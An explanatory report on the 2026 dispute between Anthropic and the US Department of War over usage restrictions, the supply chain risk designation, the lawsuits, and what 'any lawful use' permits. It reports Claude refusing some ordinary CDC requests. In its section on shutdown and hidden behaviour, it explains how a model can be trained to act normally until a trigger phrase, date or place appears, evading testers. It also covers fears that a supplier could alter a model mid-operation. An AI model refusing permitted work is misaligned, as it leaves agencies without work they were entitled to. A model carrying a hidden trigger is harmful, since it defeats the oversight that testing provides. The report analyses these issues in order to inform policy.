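# Whether AI companies may refuse lawful military and government uses of their models

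## Background: the suppliers, the contracts and the dispute of 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI build frontier models and have agreed to supply them to the US Department of Defense (the Department), which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War. A company that sells a model can set usage restrictions, which are conditions that forbid some lawful uses. In 2026 the Department demanded that its suppliers drop their usage restrictions and accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Department excluded the company from its supply chain.

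Anthropic develops the Claude models and argues publicly for AI safety. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated with the Department himself. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth set the Department's policy, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, handled the talks. Much of what outsiders know about those talks comes from the litigation that followed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), using emails, draft contract language and sworn statements. She ruled mostly for Anthropic, but her account relies almost entirely on facts that neither side contested.

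### How a model reaches the military

Frontier models reach the military by three routes, which often overlap.

In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement directly with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the Department's work. Developers can also supply models for GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for its own staff. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that it opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini models, for jobs such as writing documents and doing research with sensitive but unclassified information.

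Models can also reach the Department through a prime contractor, a company that contracts directly with the government and may build other firms' products into what it delivers. The main example in this dispute is the data-analysis company Palantir. In March, The Next Web (2026), citing CNBC, described Claude as one of the main tools inside Maven Smart System, the Palantir product that US forces in the Middle East were using to handle their operational data. The Department contracts with Palantir, which has a separate contract with Anthropic.

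The remaining route is through cloud providers, which run the model on servers that meet the government's security standards and sell access to it. Anthropic partnered with both Palantir and Amazon Web Services in November 2024, so a single deployment can involve both a cloud provider and a prime contractor. Anthropic's part ends when it hands over the model. The cloud providers and the Department then test each new version before the Department clears it for operational use.

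A supplier lists its restrictions in a usage policy. Customers accept the policy as part of the contract, so breaking the policy also breaks the contract. When the Department uses the model through a partner's platform, the partner agrees to the policy too. Anthropic wrote a looser policy for the Department's work than for the general public. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, certain intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the two uses at the centre of the dispute. In public Amodei has usually called them "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions, so they bound the Department only by contract.

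### From first use to the ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's versions for national-security customers. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified work. The $200 million agreement followed in July. In August Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The two restrictions applied throughout, and Lin found that the Department did not treat them as a security risk during this period.

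The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. It wanted to replace them with a clause letting the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Officials also word this any-lawful-use clause as "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two.

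Amodei and Michael then exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei's argument was largely technical. Anthropic had concluded from training and testing Claude that the model was not safe for either use. On 15 January he wrote that the company's proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Department's expertise in running operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

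By then Hegseth had made the demand a rule for every supplier. In a memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into any Department contract for AI services.

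Both sides also made their case in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies in a long essay in January, and returned to the subject in a New York Times interview on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense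 Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national-security systems, and it lets the government exclude that supplier.

### The refusal and the response

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human involvement, might one day be critical to national defense, but that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values,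 and argued that where it is legal, this is because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The government, he wrote, can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He concluded that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request", and offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

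President Trump replied on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. He ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department.

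A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that the Department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and that the company's real aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which, as worded, covered business unrelated to defense.

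Anthropic answered the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. It wrote that it had served the military on classified networks since June 2024 and that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected "a single government mission". It denied that Hegseth had the legal power to control what contractors did outside their work for the Department and promised to sue. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department.

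The charge that Anthropic sought a "veto" rests on one of the few points on which the two sides' accounts differ. Michael says Anthropic's leaders asked for an approval role, meaning the power to permit or refuse a particular use when it arises. He cites a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, he says, they told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Even by Michael's account, the calls would have concerned only the two prohibited uses.

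### The designations, the lawsuits and the end of the contract

On 2 March Michael argued for a designation in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and had grown further when it asked for an approval role and began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He was referring to a remark that an unnamed executive had made to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

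Hegseth made the designation on 3 March under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, grew out of a 2010 law and lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from procurements for national-security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here," but no agreement followed. The Pentagon announced the designation publicly on 5 March (Fortune, 2026), and that week the Department's Chief Information Officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

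Civilian agencies had already started to act on the President's post. The Treasury, the State Department and the Office of Personnel Management were among those that stopped using Claude or cancelled work with Anthropic, some within hours. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stayed in place, would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

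Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each statute. In the Northern District of California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March blocking the President's and Hegseth's orders and the § 3252 designation, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. A panel of the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation and on 25 September rejected Anthropic's challenge to it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The panel split two to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably do so.

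Lin's rulings left the Department free to change suppliers, and the § 4713 designation stayed in force, so the Department went ahead with removing Claude, though this took longer than planned. In early October Pentagon officials confirmed to the BBC that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) summarizes the BBC's findings, which suggest why the change was slow. The military had integrated Claude deeply into its main intelligence and data systems, where it sorted satellite images and drone footage and helped analysts identify potential targets. Officials conceded in September that they had moved only about 90 percent of the classified work off Claude. Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the start of October, including in operations against Iran.

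### Three questions in one dispute

In his post of 27 February, Hegseth argued that a company must not limit the military's lawful choices, that Anthropic's terms put American troops at risk, and that every military contractor must therefore stop dealing with Anthropic. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

Whether a supplier may limit what a government lawfully does with its product is a question about authority. It sets elected officials' control over the armed forces against a private firm's freedom to decide what it sells and on what terms. The question would arise even if Anthropic's two restrictions had been quite different.

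Whether these two restrictions are wise depends on how reliably current models would perform in a weapon, what the law already lets agencies do with Americans' data, and how the contract defines the uses it forbids. Someone might think Anthropic is fully entitled to set limits but drew these ones badly, or might want exactly these limits but prefer that Congress impose them.

The two sides agree that a government may choose another supplier if one insists on its terms. Amodei called the choice of contractors the Department's "prerogative", and Lin wrote that the Department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The two sides disagree about the government's further measures: the order to all federal agencies, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, the supply chain risk designation, and the threat to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

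## What a usage restriction can and cannot enforce

A supplier can try to enforce a usage restriction by training the model to refuse certain tasks, by using software to detect or block forbidden uses, or by writing the restriction into the contract and relying on the customer to comply. All three apply to commercial users of Claude. The Department used Claude Gov, where Anthropic had almost no monitoring and could not block any use, so the two restrictions depended on the contract, and much of the argument in 2026 was about powers that Anthropic did not have.

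### The layers of protection

The supplier shapes the model through training, which it controls completely until delivery. Anthropic, for example, uses alignment techniques that aim to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. After delivery, the model either refuses a request or carries it out, and the supplier cannot see which unless it has another way to monitor use.

Training a model to follow a usage restriction will let some forbidden tasks through and block some legitimate ones, partly because the model can judge only from the material it is given. If someone asks Claude to sort the vehicles in a set of drone images by type, the request may look the same whether an officer will study the answer or a weapon will act on it. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that models' responses can also diverge from the goals of the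 people who trained them, and that this risk grows when a model acts with little supervision.

In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's mission, and an email in the contract negotiations described the problem as "now almost resolved". Government lawyers later cited the refusals repeatedly as a reason to distrust the company. Lin found no evidence in the record that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic had handled them. The episode is weak evidence of bad faith, but it shows that a supplier's design choices can unintentionally hold up government work.

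The next layer is software that runs alongside the model. On commercial Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity it considers harmful as it happens and sometimes intervene, which may mean blocking the request. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change the model's answer. Officials with access to the scores could use them to supervise their own staff.

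Under Anthropic's usage policy, users agree not to use Claude for "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". For the Department's work, this was what Lin calls "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic could not directly see what the Department did with the model. To enforce the policy, Anthropic would have to find out about a breach and then complain, sue or end the agreement. Where the Department used Claude through a prime contractor such as Palantir, Anthropic would presumably have to complain to the contractor first.

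Such a limit still has some force, although the supplier has to rely on the customer's good faith. Agencies and contractors have lawyers who are responsible for keeping them within their contracts, and an official who objects to a forbidden task can cite the contract. The Department evidently expected the terms to constrain it, since it spent months trying to remove them.

The appeals court in Washington described Claude's limits differently. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the judges pointed to restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Both courts can be right, because Lin was describing the usage policy and the appeals judges were describing limits inside the product. The CDC refusals fit the appeals judges' description, but they happened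 on the commercial model, and Lin's order records no refusal by Claude Gov. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, swore that outside the contract dispute the company had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance, which is slightly at odds with the CDC refusals.

### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Lin found that once Anthropic had handed over a model, the company could not access it, alter it, shut it down or view officials' prompts. The deployed model also did not change with use.

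Anthropic could not patch Claude as a software company patches an operating system. To change Claude's behaviour, it had to train a new model, which completely replaced the old one. Before the Department approved a new model, testers from the Department and the cloud providers gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behaviour with that of other models and with human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, and only responded to the Department's feedback and requests.

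Most of this comes from sworn statements by two Anthropic employees, Ramasamy and the company's chief science officer, both of whom had an interest in the outcome. But the government had a strong reason to contradict them and offered no evidence that they were wrong. Its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's account of the testing in their brief.

### One forbidden request and four different powers

Officials used words like "veto" and "control" for powers that work quite differently in practice. Suppose an intelligence analyst at the Department has bought location and web-browsing records covering an American city and asks Claude Gov to combine them into a profile of every resident. Suppose also that the Department's lawyers consider this legal but the contract forbids it as mass surveillance.

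Both parties accepted the contract's prohibition before the work began, and the analyst can look it up without contacting Anthropic. To respect it, she would have to use another tool or do without the profiles. But the monitor cannot stop her if she ignores it, so Claude Gov may well produce the profiles, and Anthropic will probably never hear of it. The Department's own staff would make the first judgement about what the contract means in borderline cases, such as a request covering one street.

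If Anthropic had to approve individual uses, the analyst's superior would have to contact the company, describe the task and wait for a yes or no. Anthropic's staff would be judging a particular operation, and they would need information they currently cannot see, some of it classified.

Michael's charge that Anthropic wanted an approval role rests on the meeting of 4 December 2025 and the real-time calls that he says its leaders required for any exception. His memorandum of 2 March gave no basis for the charge, and he described the meeting in a sworn declaration three weeks later. Lin read what Michael described as an offer to permit exceptions to the usage policy. On that reading, a call could only have loosened the restriction, because without one the analyst's request would be refused, and a company that never grants exceptions has no approval role.

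Michael's worry is still understandable. A commander who needed an exception in the middle of an operation would depend on a company executive answering the phone and agreeing. This problem comes from deciding exceptions case by case. The parties could have avoided it by writing exceptions into the contract or allowing none.

Anthropic might also learn of the profiles, perhaps from a whistleblower, and withdraw its service. This would affect every Claude user at the Department, not just the analyst. A company that runs its own software online can cut off a customer at once, but Anthropic could not switch off a model it had already delivered. It would have to end the agreement, refuse to supply new versions and ask the Department or its partners to take the old one down.

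Even a slow withdrawal can give a supplier leverage. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a conceptual paper on military dependence on commercial models, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that the possibility of withdrawal changes bargaining power once an institution has built its work around one model. The Department's experience supports their argument. It wanted to stop using Claude, yet Hegseth's own order required Anthropic to keep providing services for up to six months during the changeover. Amodei's offers to help with a move to another supplier are evidence against the idea that he planned to threaten a sudden exit.

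Finally, Anthropic could train the next version of Claude Gov to refuse to profile Americans in bulk. The new model would then refuse the analyst's request, which the old one would have carried out. Unlike the contract, this could stop her, provided the training worked. If Anthropic announced the change, the Department could reject the new version and keep the old one, but frontier models improve quickly, so it would soon have a less capable model than the newest available. If Anthropic concealed the change, the Department would have to discover it in testing.

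### The question about a military operation

Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude, so it had to learn about any breach from other people. This makes the third incident in the government's case somewhat important. In that incident, an Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin's order does not name the operation, but press accounts identified it as the one in Venezuela.

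Few facts are known. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the use illegal or immoral, or had some other concern. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and he wrote that the terms with the prime contractor "clearly permitted" it. According to Stanciuc, the appeals court described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. Such a dispute sounds more serious than a passing comment, but it isn't an attempt to interfere.

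The Department could reasonably object to a vendor's executive discussing a live operation with another company. But a supplier that can't read the prompts or the risk scores has few ways to check whether its contract is being followed, other than asking. If the government treats a question as evidence of a security risk, the supplier can hardly check at all. A contract could instead let an auditor with a security clearance inspect the logs afterward, which would keep the company out of operations while still allowing some enforcement of the restriction.

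### Shutdown, drift and hidden behaviour

In his memorandum, Michael also gave technical reasons to fear Anthropic. The most alarming was that the company might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. In a declaration of 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

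Michael's next declaration, a week later, no longer mentioned interference in mid-operation and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to the deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". Lin treated the government's silence on the evidence as a concession that the risk of interference in mid-operation was "entirely unfounded".

Michael had also warned of drift, meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. A static model cannot degrade this way, and Anthropic could not feed new data into a model it had already delivered. A static model does go out of date as the world changes, but this happens to every supplier's models, regardless of usage restrictions.

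A more realistic problem is what Wei and Shu call "version drift." A supplier's replacement model may make different mistakes or refuse different requests, even if the supplier meant only to make improvements. Wei and Shu recommend that military customers secure the right to keep using a version they have tested and to return to it if a new one is unsatisfactory. The Department already had much of this protection, since it did not dispute that it controlled when future Anthropic models would go into use.

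The government's remaining fear was that an update could contain hidden behaviour, which its lawyers called "model poisoning". They argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy views. Anthropic answered that the Department tests each model before using it, on the kinds of task it plans to use it for. The government produced no evidence that these tests were inadequate. It had also begun an audit of the Anthropic technology already on its systems, and did not claim that the audit had found any tampering.

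Even so, tests cannot rule out hidden behavior. Testing a model with prompts shows how it behaves on those prompts and similar ones. Someone could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase, date or place name appears, and testers who did not know the trigger would probably miss it. Inspecting the model's internal workings might help, but researchers cannot yet read them fully enough to certify that nothing is hidden there. On this point, the Department's worry is technically sound.

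It is much less clear that the worry is specific to Anthropic. When the appeals court heard the case in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply to every frontier model, and the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than comparable AI. Unpredictability was also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons.

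The government's remaining argument was that a company that objects to certain uses cannot be trusted, because it has a motive to sabotage them. This argument has some merit, but not much. Anthropic had told the Department exactly which uses it objected to, so testers knew where to look for sabotage. A supplier that intended to sabotage its model would do better to accept the Department's terms and hide its objections.

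The appeals court did not need to find such a motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the majority in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) as asking "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that this would treat as a risk any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Department finds unreasonable. Whatever its legal merits, the majority's approach blurs the practical difference between a concealed change to the model and an open restriction, which the Department can read before it signs and plan around.

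The Department can reduce its exposure to all of these risks without settling whether it trusts the supplier. Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software between the models and their users, which would route tasks to models, keep the logs and require human approval before anyone acts on an answer. If one supplier withdrew or changed its model, another's could take over. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also lists "operational controls" among the milder measures that Hegseth failed to consider. These controls would protect best against withdrawal and unwelcome updates, and less well against subtle hidden behaviour unless officials routinely compared answers from several models. If the government alone kept the logs, Anthropic would still have no way to tell whether the Department was respecting its restrictions.

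Dropping the two restrictions would not have removed the danger of a poisoned update, because a supplier can sign an any-lawful-use clause and still hide something in its next model. The government's lawyers wrote that the concern applied "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped the government's measures just by accepting its terms on 27 February.

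## What "any lawful use" permits, and who decides what is lawful

The two restrictions existed only in the contract, so replacing them with an any-lawful-use clause would have left the law as the only limit on what the Department did with Claude. How strict that limit is depends on which rules count as law and who can interpret and rewrite them.

### What the memorandum ordered

The passage on "Responsible AI" in Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January required the Department of War (DoW) to put the "any lawful use" clause into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured" by 8 July 2026. This wording covers direct agreements with developers and, on a natural reading, cloud subscriptions and contracts with firms such as Palantir that build a model into another product. It does not distinguish between a model that writes job descriptions and one that helps to pick targets.

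Hegseth did not define "lawful" or supply the text of the clause. A law firm's note on LexBlog, written after his 12 January speech on the strategy, said the Department had not yet released the clause's wording. In the speech, he defined responsible AI as truthful AI "employed securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

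The memorandum also directs the Department to use models free from "usage policy constraints". Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, reads this in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) as covering refusals and filters that a supplier builds into its system, as well as contract terms. On that reading, a company could sign the clause and still fail to meet the requirement if its model declined a lawful request. "Usage policy" sounds more like a document than a trained habit of refusing, but Hegseth's purpose, to remove limits on lawful military uses, fits both.

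No statute required such a clause. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, explains that an agency buying ordinary commercial software normally starts from the vendor's own terms, including its usage policy, and must negotiate, and often pay more, for broader rights. The $200 million agreements of 2025 were "other transactions", contracts for research and prototypes that are exempt from most standard purchasing rules and contain whatever terms the two sides agree. The memorandum turned one possible result of those negotiations into the Department's fixed demand. The memorandum applies only to the Department, but the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a similar term for civilian agencies. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA had issued its AI policy by October.

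An any-lawful-use clause gives the government no new legal powers. If the contract also names particular laws, the supplier may be able to treat a violation of them as a breach of contract. For example, a company normally could not sue the government for searching other people in violation of the Fourth Amendment, but it could sue or end the agreement if the government had promised the company that it would not conduct such searches.

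### The rules behind the word "lawful"

Whether a military use of AI is lawful could depend on at least five kinds of rules, and the executive branch can change some of them on its own.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The Constitution | The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches | Congress and the states, by amendment; courts can change how they read it |
| Statutes | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto |
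| The law of armed conflict | The duty to distinguish civilians from military targets | States, through treaties and long practice |
| Executive orders | Executive Order 12333, on intelligence work | The president alone |
| Department policies | Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems | The Department alone |

Rules in the last two rows tend to be the most specific, and a new administration can replace them quickly. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, not statute. "Lawful" may not even cover such policies, because a directive binds the Department's staff, but someone who violates it has not necessarily broken a law. The contract terms published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) list "law, regulation, or Department policy" separately, which suggests that the drafters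 saw a difference.

Hegseth's memorandum made these lower rules easier to loosen. He told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to bring all AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements", so the Department could set a rule aside without rewriting it. Michael, who was then asking Anthropic to rely on the principle of lawful use, was told to create the board. The memorandum does not name any safeguard to remove, and Congress has put at least one check on waivers. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told Hendrix that the Department must report to Congress when it waives its safeguards on autonomous weapons.

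The higher rules may already forbid some of what Anthropic wanted to exclude. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) describes the puzzle. If mass surveillance is illegal, and autonomous weapons would probably violate international law under current conditions, then "any lawful purpose" arguably excludes both, and Anthropic did not need exceptions. Most likely, neither side expected the government to read the law that way. A company has reason to seek an explicit ban, and the government has reason to resist one, mainly where people disagree about what the law allows.

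### Who interprets the law

The Department's own lawyers are usually the first to judge whether a use is lawful. They are either civilians in a general counsel's office or military lawyers who advise commanders. Harder questions may go to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department. The executive branch treats OLC's opinions as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. OLC's lawyers work for the president whose plans they review, and some of their opinions are secret.

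Courts can reject an OLC opinion, but only in a case brought by someone with standing, which requires showing that the government's action has harmed them or is about to. People under secret surveillance rarely know about it, let alone have proof. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten written in consultation with a national-security lawyer, says that courts have mostly refused standing to people who challenge the president's claimed power to order foreign intelligence surveillance. The claim has therefore become the executive's working definition of what is lawful, although no court has endorsed it.

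A supplier is hardly better placed to challenge the government's interpretation. Tillipman describes the government as "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". Under a standard federal contract, a company that disagrees must normally keep performing and seek a remedy afterwards, usually money. "Other transaction" agreements include this procedure only if the parties write it in. The contested use may have ended months or years before anyone rules on the dispute.

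### The surveillance programmes after 2001

The years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 show what can happen when officials decide in secret what is lawful. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, to intercept some international communications without a warrant and to collect telephone and internet records in bulk. In 2008 Congress ordered the agencies' internal watchdogs to review the programme, and the Inspectors General of the DOJ, DOD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) published an unclassified version of their findings the following July.

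Passages of the review in Emptywheel's *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report* (2009) show that OLC addressed the actual surveillance programme only after it had begun, though John Yoo, a deputy there, had already written preliminary opinions about hypothetical surveillance. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme. Yoo's opinion followed on 2 November, according to *Terrorist Surveillance Program Unplugged*. Jay Bybee, Yoo's superior at OLC, told investigators that he was never cleared to know about the programme.

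FISA was the obvious obstacle because it generally requires a warrant for this kind of interception. The Department of Justice (2020) describes a classified February 2002 memorandum in which Yoo argued that Congress had never clearly said it meant to restrict the president's warrantless surveillance for national security. He concluded that FISA therefore did not apply when the president acted as commander-in-chief. Yet FISA allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war. Congress would have had little reason to write that rule if it thought a wartime president needed no permission.

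According to the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), the inspectors general found that Yoo's memos omitted important cases and legal provisions and had not gone through OLC's usual "rigorous peer review". The Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* reports that they called the White House's reliance on one relatively junior lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate".

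Yoo's successors at the Justice Department reassessed the programme in 2004, and many officials threatened to resign over it. The administration changed parts of it and later moved the rest under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. In January 2009, days before Bush left office, OLC disavowed several of its post-2001 opinions, including the one on FISA, and wrote that no one should treat them as authoritative "for any purpose".

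In 2006 a federal judge in Detroit held the NSA's warrantless wiretapping illegal, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency had listened to them. The NSA also collected telephone records in bulk, with approval from the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and continued to do so after Edward Snowden leaked documents about it in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that the statute the government relied on had never authorised the bulk collection. Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended it that November.

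Michael told DefenseScoop in February 2026 that the government writes surveillance laws and "we've always complied" (*Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon'*, 2026). The record of the NSA's programme is hard to reconcile with "always". It gives some support to his faith in institutions, since government lawyers forced the first changes and Congress eventually ended the bulk collection. But those corrections took between two and a half and fourteen years, and the last depended on a leak.

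If a supplier had agreed to "any lawful use" in 2002 and asked about the programme, the government would have said it was lawful, but the supplier could not have read the legal opinion saying so. Telephone companies were in roughly this position. After customers sued them, Congress gave them immunity in 2008, provided that they had received written assurances that the president had authorised the work and that it was lawful. Those assurances protected the companies even where the government's legal reasoning later did not hold up.

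A contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans would have applied regardless of how Yoo and OLC interpreted FISA, although the supplier would probably never have learned of a breach.

### One limit in three wordings

Whether a limit survives a change of policy can depend on its wording. Suppose Department policy lets analysts search purchased location records only for a named person under investigation, and no statute addresses such searches. A supplier wants the same limit in its contract with the Department, signed on 1 June 2026. A year later, the Secretary replaces the policy with one that lets analysts search the records of an entire city.

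The contract might allow the Department to use the model "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law and policy". At signing, this clause forbids the city-wide search because the policy does. Once the policy changes, the clause forbids nothing that the new policy allows, and the supplier has no ground for complaint. Without the words "and policy", the clause might not have forbidden the search even at signing.

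Alternatively, the Department might promise to search location records with the model only "as its policy in force on 1 June 2026 allows". The city-wide search would then remain a breach of contract after the policy changed, although the Department could still run it with another company's product. The contract would also preserve the old policy's weaknesses, such as any power it gave a senior official to grant exceptions. If part of the policy is classified, the supplier may not know exactly what it has agreed to.

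A free-standing ban would say that the Department "will not use the model to search purchased location records except for a named person under investigation". Because this ban does not depend on anyone's policy, it forbids the city-wide search both before and after the change. It would still forbid the search if Congress passed a statute permitting it. The parties could still dispute what "under investigation" means, but they chose those words together, and the Secretary could not settle the dispute by issuing a new directive.

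OpenAI believes that its own contract works like the dated version, because it says the agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published text does not achieve this, because it cites one directive by its date but gives no date for the main permission, "all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". They compare this wording with *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which savings banks had promised regulators to comply with "all applicable statutes". The Supreme Court took this to include statutes passed later. Washington Technology is more cautious, because unpublished parts of the contract might contain a phrase such as "as in effect on" a given date. Based on the published text alone, Howard and Versweyveld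 have the better argument.

They are less persuasive when they doubt that any such freeze could bind the government. In one of their main cases, a railway had promised a couple free travel for life. Congress later banned free passes, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the promise. This shows that a contract cannot permit what Congress has since forbidden. But the Department would break no law by honoring a usage restriction on something that has since become legal.

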